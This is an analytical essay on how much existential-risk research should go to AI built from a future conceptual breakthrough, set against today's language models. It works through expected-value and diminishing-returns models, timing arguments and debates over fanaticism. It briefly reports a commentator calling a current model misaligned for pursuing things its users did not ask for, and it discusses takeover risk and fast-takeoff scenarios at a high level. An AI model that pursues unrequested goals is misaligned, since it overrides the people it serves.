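# Whether existential-risk work should prioritise unlikely conceptual breakthroughs in AI

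## What the question is, and what a breakthrough would change

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could remove. For some decades philosophers and computer scientists have counted advanced artificial intelligence among the possible sources of such a risk. They worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does at least as well as people at most or all intellectual tasks, and about superintelligence, which far exceeds people at nearly everything. Such a system might pursue goals that its makers never intended and be too capable for anyone to stop. It might also give a small group the means to do enormous damage.

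People working to reduce existential risk from AI have limited time, and much of their work concerns systems like those companies already sell. Some of them suspect that a different kind of AI, based on an idea nobody has had yet, could make much of that work useless. The idea probably won't arrive soon, so the question is how much scarce talent should go to preparing for it anyway.

Cremer and Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* that defining existential risk in terms of lost value ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable. This is a fair objection to "lost potential", which two people can understand very differently, but it is weaker when the outcome is extinction.

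### What counts as a conceptual breakthrough

A conceptual breakthrough here means a new idea about how to build AI that greatly raises capability and is not just more scale or a refinement of known methods. Modern deep learning, which dates from around 2010, is one example. Before it, programmers who wanted a computer to recognise a cat often specified by hand the features the program should look for. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which learn the features from examples.

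One example of a refinement is Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 re-estimate of formulas that Kaplan and colleagues had published two years earlier. The formulas relate a language model's error to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. The new estimates let developers train better models with the same computation. This was worth a great deal of money, but it did not change the kind of model or the way it was trained.

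The current paradigm is AI built by learning and search with large amounts of computation and data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines it similarly. The paradigm includes today's large language models and also agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps. In the continuation scenario, dangerous AI arrives through this paradigm. In the breakthrough scenario, it arrives through a conceptual breakthrough that departs from the paradigm.

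Many ideas fall between breakthrough and refinement. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists the major advances that led to today's models, including the transformer of 2017, the network design behind current language models, and test-time compute, the practice since 2024 of letting a model reason at length before it answers. Test-time compute could be called a breakthrough, but it is a form of search and so falls within the current paradigm. People who prepare for a departure from that paradigm have something stranger in mind.

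Alexander also suggests judging a proposed new paradigm by picturing AI designs as an evolutionary tree and asking how far back the new system and today's language models share an ancestor. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may come from another deep-learning design, which puts the fork just before the transformer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, wants to combine deep learning with something else, which would be like grafting a second tree onto the first. The further back the fork, the less of today's safety research would probably carry over.

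### What a breakthrough would change

Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), describes a scenario that people worried about AI commonly discussed ten or twenty years ago. In it, a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

If something like this happened, a government that monitored large data centres would not detect the work, because the team would not need one. Companies that had promised to test each generation of models before building the next would have no earlier generations to test. Researchers who knew in detail how language models go wrong might know little about the new system.

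In their safety plans, Shah and colleagues assume that AI capability will not leap far in a single step as long as the inputs to AI research grow gradually. This lets them test safety methods on each generation and repair the ones that fail. They also assume that developers will keep using learning and search, so that a reliable judgement of whether an AI's action is good or bad can steer its training. If progress stalled, they think their approach would fail gracefully, since the most dangerous systems would not arrive. If a new paradigm displaced the current one, they expect that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and that they would have to rethink their approach from the bottom up.

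Alexander expects a much less dramatic change. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks most of that time went on scaling up, which the big laboratories have now done. They could therefore give a new idea enormous computing power almost at once. He also expects them to look for new ideas only when language models stop improving, so the new paradigm would start roughly where the old one stopped. On this view, a breakthrough would change how AI systems work, but the same companies would stay in charge and progress would continue at about the same rate.

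Breakthroughs could differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending largely on how much computing power they need. Regulators and the large laboratories would keep their current position if a new idea worked only in a giant data centre, but not if it worked on a few machines. Nobody can know which it will be until somebody has the idea, which is a large part of why preparation is hard.

### How the question turned round

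Before large language models, sceptics about AI risk said that dangerous AI would need several unlikely breakthroughs, so the risk could wait. Many people who worried about the risk agreed that dangerous AI would need such breakthroughs, but not that the risk could wait. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* records a grant to Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. The applicants said in the project summary that the world would probably not have to deal with superintelligent systems for many years, and that they did not expect developers to build them with the architectures of the time.

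In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that, other things equal, people should prefer to work early and to work on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when a given risk will arrive, extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably take up the problem later. He concluded that people might be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon, even though he thought those scenarios relatively unlikely, because there would be no time to address them later.

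The current paradigm has since advanced a long way. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge wrote that Anthropic's model Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yet Keumars Afifi-Sabet, in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*, observes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 families still use the frameworks and architectures of earlier language models. Good behaviour has not kept up with ability.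 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), finds OpenAI's newest flagship very intelligent but also "pretty misaligned", by which he means that it pursues things its users did not ask for.

Many people now expect the danger, if it comes, to come from systems like today's. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says that what models still lack to greatly surpass humanity is no longer intelligence but know-how, plumbing and experimentation, as Anjaly Raj reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects progress to accelerate again in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Both men sell AI, which is a reason to discount their claims. But for anyone who broadly agrees with them, the unlikely case is now dangerous AI that departs from the current paradigm,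 rather than dangerous AI in general.

People once used "unlikely things can wait" as a reason to do no work on AI risk at all. Today someone who takes the risk very seriously can use the same words as a reason to set breakthroughs aside and work on language models. Cotton-Barratt's argument does not fully apply to this newer position. It depended largely on his neglected scenario being an early one, because people who face an early danger cannot leave it to their successors. If a breakthrough comes late, others may have time to deal with it.

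The older form of the question also persists. According to Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese news report, LeCun still holds that scaling up language models will not produce human-level intelligence and that machines need to learn how the physical world works. For someone with his view, a departure from language models is the only way to reach AGI, so it makes little sense to treat it as a remote possibility.

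### Three claims that people run together

A breakthrough may be possible without deserving attention, and it may deserve some attention without deserving priority over other work. Arguments on this subject often start from the claim that a breakthrough is possible and conclude that it should take priority, with little reasoning in between.

In the original post of *Foom and doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made many years earlier are rather rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. Such a breakthrough could still be possible in AI, but that is a weak claim.

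Justifying some attention to unlikely breakthroughs also requires a principle about risk. Huw Price supplies one in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023): the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Human extinction is about as disastrous as failures get, so a breakthrough would have to be very improbable to deserve no thought at all. But this principle only rules out ignoring the subject, and a researcher who spends one afternoon a month on it already meets that standard.

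Deciding whether to prioritise work on unlikely breakthroughs means comparing it with whatever else the researcher would have done. The comparison depends on how likely each scenario is, how much a person can do about it in advance, and how many others are already working on it. The size of the disaster doesn't help, because extinction through a language model would be just as bad as extinction through some brainlike machine that nobody has yet designed.

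One can consistently accept that a conceptual breakthrough is possible and reject the claim that existential-risk work should prioritise it. Shah and colleagues grant that a paradigm shift could happen and say that they must stay ready to revise their plans. They still prioritise risks where they can foresee how the dangerous capability would arise, and leave more speculative ones to future research.

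### What preparation consists of

Preparation means work that people do before a breakthrough so that they can handle its risks. It comes in four kinds.

- Theory: a researcher works out how one might give safe motives to an AI that learns the way a brain does, before anyone has built such an AI.
- Monitoring: somebody keeps track of who is pursuing new designs. In August 2026, for example, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), reported that two senior model-builders had left OpenAI and Google to work on next-generation architectures. One of them, Jerry Tworek, had long believed that large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was the last missing piece, and no longer thinks that it has led to AGI.
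- Institutions: legislators write a testing rule that applies to any system with a certain dangerous ability, instead of any system whose makers used more than a certain amount of computing power. The rule would then cover a powerful system that somebody built cheaply.
- People in reserve: a funder pays researchers whose daily work is on language models to keep up with neuroscience as well, so that they could change subject within weeks.

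Developing theory is a riskier bet than training people, because a theory of the wrong kind of AI may be worth very little, while a person who has trained for the wrong kind can still learn about the right one.

### One researcher, two scenarios

A small example shows how the comparison works. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that dangerous AI is certain to arrive, with a 90% chance that it comes through the current paradigm and a 10% chance that it comes through a breakthrough. A researcher has one year to work on reducing the risk. If she works on current systems and dangerous AI comes through the current paradigm, she lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 10 in a million, because many others already work on those systems. If she works on the breakthrough scenario and it happens, she lowers the chance by 100 in a million, because hardly anyone has worked on it.

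The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Her year on current systems has an expected value of 0.9 × 10, or 9 in a million, and her year on the breakthrough has an expected value of 0.1 × 100, or 10 in a million. The 9 in a million is the opportunity cost of the breakthrough work, meaning the value of the best other use of the same year. The breakthrough work has a slightly higher expected value, so she should choose it.

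So far she has had an unfair advantage, because the figure of 100 assumes that she knows what the new AI will look like. She does not. The relevance factor is the usefulness of work done now, compared with the same work done once the form of the AI is known. If it is one half, her 100 shrinks to 50 and the expected value to 5 in a million, and she should stay with current systems. In symbols, breakthrough work wins when

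*p* × *r* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

where *p* is the probability of the breakthrough scenario, *r* the relevance factor, *b* the good she would do there if she knew the form of the AI, and *c* the good she would do on current systems in the continuation scenario. With the numbers above, *r* has to be greater than 0.9.

If *r* is 1 again and a second researcher faces the same choice, that researcher should work on current systems. The first has taken the easiest problems, so the second would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 60 in a million in the breakthrough scenario. That gives an expected value of 6 in a million, less than the 9 in a million from work on current systems. The choice depends on marginal value, the good that one more unit of work does given all the work that others will do. An argument that favours preparing for a breakthrough for one person may well favour work on current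 systems for the next.

The example leaves out work that helps in both scenarios, and it uses guesses as if they were measurements. Cremer and Kemp think expected-value reasoning under uncertainty is itself hard to justify.

### Who holds what

Alexander is answering sceptics who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He thinks current trends remain the best guide even if a new paradigm does turn out to be necessary. Shah and colleagues would focus on the current paradigm. According to the *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes expects the next generation of AI to be qualitatively different and "brainlike", and thinks it will be ruthless. Forethought argues in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if the critical period is two to ten years away, which leaves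 some room for ideas that are not imminent. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* favours a mix of work aimed at different time horizons.

Two further positions are about how to decide, whatever one expects of AI. Fanaticism, in decision theory, is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good that is certain. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before the evidence is conclusive.

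## Models of where an extra researcher does most good

The researcher in the invented example knew how much good a year of her work would do in each scenario. Real researchers don't know this, and it matters as much as the probabilities. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt proposed estimating it from how much work everyone else will do on each problem, which is easier to guess. He compared an unlikely early arrival of AI with a more likely late one. In an appendix he sets out the same model for any two existential risks, so researchers can also use it to compare a breakthrough with the current paradigm.

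### Returns on a problem of unknown difficulty

Suppose a problem might take 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years to solve, and all four seem equally likely. The first 10 researcher-years then give a 25% chance of success. Each tenfold increase up to 10,000 adds another 25 percentage points, so the chance of success is linear in the logarithm of the work. But going from 10 to 100 takes 90 researcher-years and going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900, so each year of work in the later step adds only a tenth as much on average.

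If the chance of success is *k* log *x*, where *x* is the total work on the problem and *k* is a constant, one more unit of work adds about *k*/*x*. The marginal value of work is therefore inversely proportional to the total, which includes future work. A problem with three researchers today isn't neglected, for this purpose, if three thousand more will join them in time.

Cotton-Barratt builds his model on this. Let S be the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrives within twenty years, and L the same problem if it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value *v* of one more unit of work on either problem is the probability *p* that people will face the problem, times the chance *m* that this unit of work solves it. The chance *m* is proportional to *n*/*r*, where *r* is the total resources the problem will get and *n* is the relevance factor. (The inequality in the earlier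 example used *r* for the relevance factor. The letters here are Cotton-Barratt's.) Dividing one value by the other gives

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

The last fraction is inverted because an extra unit of resources is worth less when a problem already has more of them. The formula leaves out the constant *k*, which strictly should stay if one problem's difficulty is more uncertain than the other's. But even if one difficulty could range over six orders of magnitude and the other over only three, including *k* would change the answer by no more than a factor of two.

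He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the inputs. Their median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that work done then was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that work on late AI would get 10 times the resources. By these estimates, an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about 3.3 times as much as one on late AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

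These are guesses from a handful of colleagues, who made eight estimates of the odds after a discussion and five estimates of each of the other ratios. The resource ratio ranges from 1.4 to 30 and the odds from 0.17 to 1.7. Combining the lowest estimates gives a final ratio of about 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150. Probably nobody held either combination, but Cotton-Barratt warns that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion.

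### When early work attracts later work

He also thought this model was wrong to assume that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. So he built a growth model that goes to the opposite extreme. In it, the total work on each problem grows exponentially, and all the growth comes from work already done. Someone who raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher at every later date.

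Raising *x* by 1% adds the same amount to log *x* whether *x* is large or small. It therefore makes no difference when people need the solution, or how big the field has become by then. What matters is how much work it takes to add that 1%, and this depends on the work done so far, *h*:

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S)

The median estimate was that people had so far done three times as much work on late AI as on early AI. Multiplying 0.22 by this factor of three gives about 0.66, so work on late AI comes out about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

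The two answers differ by a factor of five because the models make different assumptions about future researchers. If many people will work on late AI over the coming decades whatever anyone does now, one more person today adds almost nothing. If they will come only because earlier researchers drew them in, joining early can bring in many others. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere in between. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that people working on late AI should choose work that attracts others.

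### When to do the work

A year earlier, Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* examined how the value of work depends on when it is done. Ord imagined someone who spent a decade working to make self-improving AI safer. It might turn out that AI was not the biggest risk, that she had picked the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord used the term nearsightedness for this problem, which she could have reduced by choosing her work later. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

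Some work is more useful when done early, though. A movement heading in the wrong direction should change course as soon as possible. Skills are more useful to people who acquire them at the start of a career. An hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of other people's work. Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. That decade is now over, and his reason for delay has mostly gone for risks from language models, which researchers can now study directly, but it applies as strongly as before to risks from an AI that nobody has designed.

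It supports the case for waiting until the form of the AI is known. If funders had paid for a hundred times as much research thirty years ago on the safety of systems built from hand-written logical rules, researchers would probably have learned very little about language models. After a breakthrough, researchers might learn more with a small grant than they would have with far more money beforehand.

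In Cotton-Barratt's direct model, only the total amount of relevant work counts, and earlier work gets no extra weight. Suppose work on the breakthrough scenario is a tenth as relevant today as it would be once the design is known. A funder then does better to save the money if the chance of having time to spend it after the breakthrough is more than one in ten, even before counting interest.

A researcher can't save a year of work for later in the same way. If she waits to work on breakthroughs, she will spend this year on current systems instead. If a breakthrough then comes early enough, she can switch to it whatever she did before, so she has to compare the two kinds of work directly.

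Waiting also fails if some of the work has to happen in sequence. Ord compared this to building a skyscraper, where each storey must be finished before the next is started. Deep research might be similar, in which case a thousand people who arrive in the last year can't replace ten who started a decade earlier. He was less sure of this than of anything else on his list, and noted that the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

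In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argued against waiting until it becomes clear when AI will transform the world. He thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the change is happening, when only the bluntest responses will be left. His median date is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. But his argument is about dates, and a new design might become visible well before it becomes dangerous. If Alexander is right that large laboratories could scale up a new idea almost at once, there may be little time for useful work; in the scenario Byrnes describes, there might be only weeks.

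In the same essay, Ord considers how much the risk of AI arriving first reduces the value of slow preparation, such as founding a research field or training people. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He also advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less keen on work that depends on the details of today's world. This advice is a reason to hesitate over some research on language models, but only a weak reason to study any particular replacement for them.

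In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), Ord agrees that work aimed at the near future is more concrete and more neglected, but he wants different people to specialise in different time horizons. He also says nobody knows whether small adjustments to current systems can take AI to very advanced levels. Getting there might instead require rare creative ideas, such as the original idea of computing with networks of simple units, and he thinks current models have yet to show they can produce such ideas. A portfolio is a sensible response to this uncertainty, but one still has to decide how much effort to put into each part.

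### Breakthrough against continuation

Cotton-Barratt's formula can at least show what that decision depends on. To use invented inputs, suppose dangerous AI is certain to come, with a 5% chance that it comes through a breakthrough, so the odds of a breakthrough are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Suppose also that safety work on current systems will get 50 times the resources of work on the breakthrough scenario, and that a unit of work done now is a fifth as relevant to the breakthrough scenario as to the continuation scenario.

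| | Early against late AI (median estimates, 2015) | Breakthrough against continuation (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of the less likely scenario | 0.22 | 0.053 |
| Relevance of work done now, less likely scenario against likelier | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Total resources, likelier scenario against less likely | 10 | 50 |
| Value of one more unit of work, less likely scenario against likelier | 3.3 | 0.53 |

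One more year of work on the breakthrough scenario is then worth about half as much as one more year on current systems. They would be worth the same if the relevance ratio were about 0.38. If an unsolved breakthrough problem is twice as likely to end in catastrophe as an unsolved continuation problem, the break-even ratio drops to 0.19, so at a ratio of 0.2 work on the breakthrough scenario is worth slightly more.

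In 2015 the unlikely scenario was also the near one, and Cotton-Barratt gave this as a separate reason to work on it, because people had a better idea of what would be useful. A conceptual breakthrough is unlikely but also hard to foresee, which lowers the relevance factor. With a relevance ratio of 1.5 instead of 0.2, the invented example would give about 3.9 instead of 0.53. Someone who cites his paper in favour of preparing for breakthroughs can still use his point about neglect, but his point about relevance now weakens their case.

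He suspected that people would neglect unlikely scenarios for a bad reason. When something with a 1% chance doesn't happen, the chance usually seems in hindsight to have been close to zero, and it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look foolish. People who prepare for an unlikely breakthrough face the same embarrassment. This is a reason to expect that too little of this work will be done, but it doesn't show how much would be enough.

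By the formula's rough estimate, with the other inputs unchanged, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when current systems will get 95 times the resources of the breakthrough scenario. The next researcher should prepare for a breakthrough if the ratio is higher than that, and otherwise work on current systems. At a ratio of 50, an extra researcher's preparation is worth only half as much as work on current systems. Some people should still prepare for a breakthrough at that ratio but, on these invented numbers, only about half as many as the ratio assumes.

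### How other people would respond

Of the three inputs, the resource ratio is the easiest to get wrong, because counting today's researchers gives only part of it. The ratio must include all the relevant work that the breakthrough problem would get if the breakthrough happened, including work done afterwards. If the new AI takes several years to become dangerous, thousands of people who now study language models will switch to working on it. The ratio might then be 5 instead of 50, and a year of preparation would be worth about a twentieth of a year on current systems. If the AI becomes dangerous within weeks, hardly anyone will have time to switch. A ratio of 500 would make preparation about five times as valuable as work on current systems.

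Nobody knows which of these would happen, and it would be a mistake to put the average of the possible resources into the formula. Suppose there is an even chance that the breakthrough problem gets 100 researcher-years in total and an even chance that it gets 2,000. The average is 1,050, which would make one more year worth 1/1,050. But the year is worth 1/100 in the first case and 1/2,000 in the second, and the average of those values is about 1/190, more than five times as much. Cotton-Barratt mentions this point in passing, but it matters more for breakthroughs than for the comparison he was making. Most of the value of preparation comes from the cases with little warning. However, sudden breakthroughs are probably also the hardest to say anything about beforehand, so the relevance factor may be lowest where help is most needed.

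Other funders may react too. If one foundation pays for breakthrough research, another may decide the subject is covered and put its money elsewhere, in which case the first grant adds less work than it paid for.

The growth model is much more favourable to work on the breakthrough scenario. If people have so far done 50 times as much work on current systems, one more unit on the breakthrough scenario is worth 0.053 × 50, or about 2.6 times as much as one on current systems. The relevance factor drops out because, in this model, early work is useful for the later work it attracts, which can be more relevant. I don't think this should persuade anyone by itself. If a frightening new kind of AI appears, people will rush to study it even if nobody wrote papers about it years before. The growth model fits better where early work determines whether newcomers can be useful at all, for example by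 giving them trained supervisors.

### Estimates that include what comes afterwards

An AI built on a conceptual breakthrough might well be more dangerous than a language model. Forethought, a research group, suggests that the current paradigm may be unusually safe because today's models learn a great deal about human values from the human writing they are first trained on. An AI trained from scratch on strategy games would start without that knowledge. This is a plausible reason to set the danger ratio in the formula above one, though nobody has measured how far above.

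Forethought's January 2026 note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies probably achieves this first, and society looks much as it does now. By 2035, the current paradigm may have hit its limits and caused a lull, and other companies or China may lead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. A departure from the current paradigm is more plausible in the two later worlds, since 2027 leaves so little time for one.

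The paper's "leverage" for each world is how much good someone could do if that world turned out to be the real one. It covers everything in Cotton-Barratt's formula except the world's probability. It also includes a factor he left out, which is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good.

To estimate how good, two of them, Mia and Will, each multiply four probabilities:

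- that no group of fewer than twenty people ends up controlling nearly everything;
- that no other catastrophe happens;
- that enough people with good values have power;
- that those people don't go badly wrong in working out their values or reconciling them with other people's.

On a scale where 1 is a near-best future, Mia values the future after the 2027 world at 0.21, after the 2035 world at 0.27 and after the 2045 world at 0.14. Will's values are 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The future after 2035 is therefore worth 1.29 times as much as the future after 2027 on Mia's numbers, and 1.54 times as much on Will's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should aim at the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by at least about 1.3 points on Mia's numbers, or 1.5 on Will's.

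According to the note, experienced researchers and policy people who can start immediately may well pass this test, because skilled people would be the scarce resource if AI came soon. Funders probably wouldn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years and easier over ten, when there is time to train people and start organisations. If this carries over to breakthroughs, an experienced researcher has a reason to stay with current systems, while a funder has more reason to pay for slow preparation. That comparison isn't in the note, and a funder's patience would also help if the current paradigm progressed slowly.

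Its estimates are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Mia and Will disagree by a factor of three to five about how good each future would be, mostly because Mia gives people with good enough values a 57% chance of having power in the 2027 world and Will gives them 16%. They call several of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 world highest. They had expected later worlds to look better, and changed their minds largely because they had not at first fully considered how China's prospects improve with time. Even if the ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 are right, they are small compared with the uncertainty about relevance, since raising relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the answer.

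### Economists on the total budget

Economists have mostly asked how much society should spend on AI risk in total. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, even without counting future generations, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head.

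In his model a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. If total spending is *x*, the risk is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

where *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of it that spending could remove, and *α* is how effective the spending is. In the baseline case the risk is 1% over ten years, spending could remove half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The average best share was 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little.

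Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a hypothetical planner acting for everyone would accept for much faster growth. If AI would raise growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%, then with their preferred level of risk aversion, the planner accepts at most about a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%.) With a lower level of risk aversion, which economists often assume for convenience, the figure is 45%. They conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify large investments in AI safety, and that the world invests far too little.

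Even if both papers are right, they don't settle how to divide the money. Jones's model has a single *x* and a single risk, so it doesn't distinguish spending on language models from spending on unknown designs. Growiec and Prettner don't divide the spending either. If society spends too little on AI safety overall, it probably spends too little on the safety of current systems as well, so overall underspending doesn't show that the next dollar should go to the most neglected area.

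### What happens if returns are not logarithmic

Jones's formula is also useful here because its returns diminish differently. It could be applied to two separate risks, with continuation 19 times as likely as a breakthrough and both equally easy to reduce. Each dollar should go wherever it removes more risk, which at first is always continuation. Breakthrough work gets its first dollar only when a dollar on continuation has become 19 times less effective, and by then spending has removed about 95% of the continuation risk it could ever remove. In Jones's baseline case, the best budget removes only two-thirds of the removable risk, so breakthrough work would get nothing.

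With logarithmic returns and the same odds, the best division is in proportion to the probabilities, so breakthrough work would get 5% of the total. The logarithm suits a problem whose difficulty could be almost anything, which fairly describes making an unknown kind of AI safe. But it can't be right for very small amounts of work, because it would make the first hour spent on a problem almost infinitely valuable. Jones's curve avoids this, but he chose it for sums on the scale of a country's GDP, and it may be a poor guide to the value of the first hundred researchers in a field.

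Smaller changes to the curve matter too. With logarithmic returns, ten times as much total work makes the next year of work worth a tenth as much. If it made the next year worth about a third as much (one over the square root of ten), Cotton-Barratt's figure of 3.3 would fall to about 1.0, and the invented figure of 0.53 for breakthrough work would fall to 0.07. If it made the next year worth about a thirtieth as much, 0.53 would rise to 3.7. Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change his conclusions. The breakthrough figure differs by a factor of about fifty between these two rates, while doubling the probability of a breakthrough from 5% to 10% changes it by a factor of about two.

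## Whether small probabilities should carry full weight

The calculations so far multiply the good that work could do by the probability that anyone will need it, so a 5% scenario counts a twentieth as much as a certain one. Hardly anyone objects to this when the stakes are ordinary. But when the stakes are human extinction and the loss of every future generation, the same multiplication can make almost any chance look worth taking. Many people suspect a trick here, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

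### The mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who stops Blaise Pascal but has forgotten his gun. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values happy days in proportion to their number, without limit. The mugger offers to repay him using magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The promise is worth 100 happy days in expectation and the wallet only one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

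One natural reply is that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promise grows. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way early in the story, when the offer is still in money, and that the mugger doesn't object. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise rises, no promise is big enough to make the deal worth taking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the blog post that introduced the problem, already explained why this reply might fail. On one formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description, but a short description can specify an enormous number. In one notation, "3^^^3" means a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people, a vastly larger number that takes only one more character to write. The stakes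 can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky had no solution, but wrote that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger.

### How small trades lead to an enormous gamble

Pascal could refuse by rejecting fanaticism, the view that a big enough promise justifies paying. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that this has a drawback. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This seems an excellent trade, and so does the next one, for a hundred years with probability 0.999². After 50,000 such trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has a less than 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

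Anyone who thinks about this case has to accept one of three unpleasant positions. They can endorse the final gamble, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. They can refuse one of the trades however much the devil adds to the payoff, which is timidity. Or they can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, makes a similar argument using strangers' lives, but concedes that many people will refuse one of the trades. So he adds another argument against them. Suppose someone would not give up a guaranteed good worth 100 for a one-in-a-billion chance of any good, however large. If they would give up a guaranteed good worth 1 for such a chance, their choice depends on the scale, because multiplying every value by 100 reverses it even though the two choices have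 the same structure. If they would keep the good worth 1, and any smaller guaranteed good, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that an astronomical good at the lower one is no better than a barely noticeable good at the higher.

Timid views also make choices depend on things nobody can affect. If goodness has a ceiling and civilisations in distant galaxies have nearly reached it, then ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe. Wilkinson similarly objects that, on some theories, whether a choice is right today could depend on how well life went for the ancient Egyptians.

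But recklessness also has absurd implications. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless person would rather play again than keep any prize the gamble can pay. Given some weak assumptions, that person must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good for certain. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. Beckstead and Thomas set out the problems on both sides without choosing between them.

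### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues for treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He says that people who don't do this have a high probability of needlessly ending up "poor and on death's door". According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this approach in 1714 to deal with the St Petersburg gamble.

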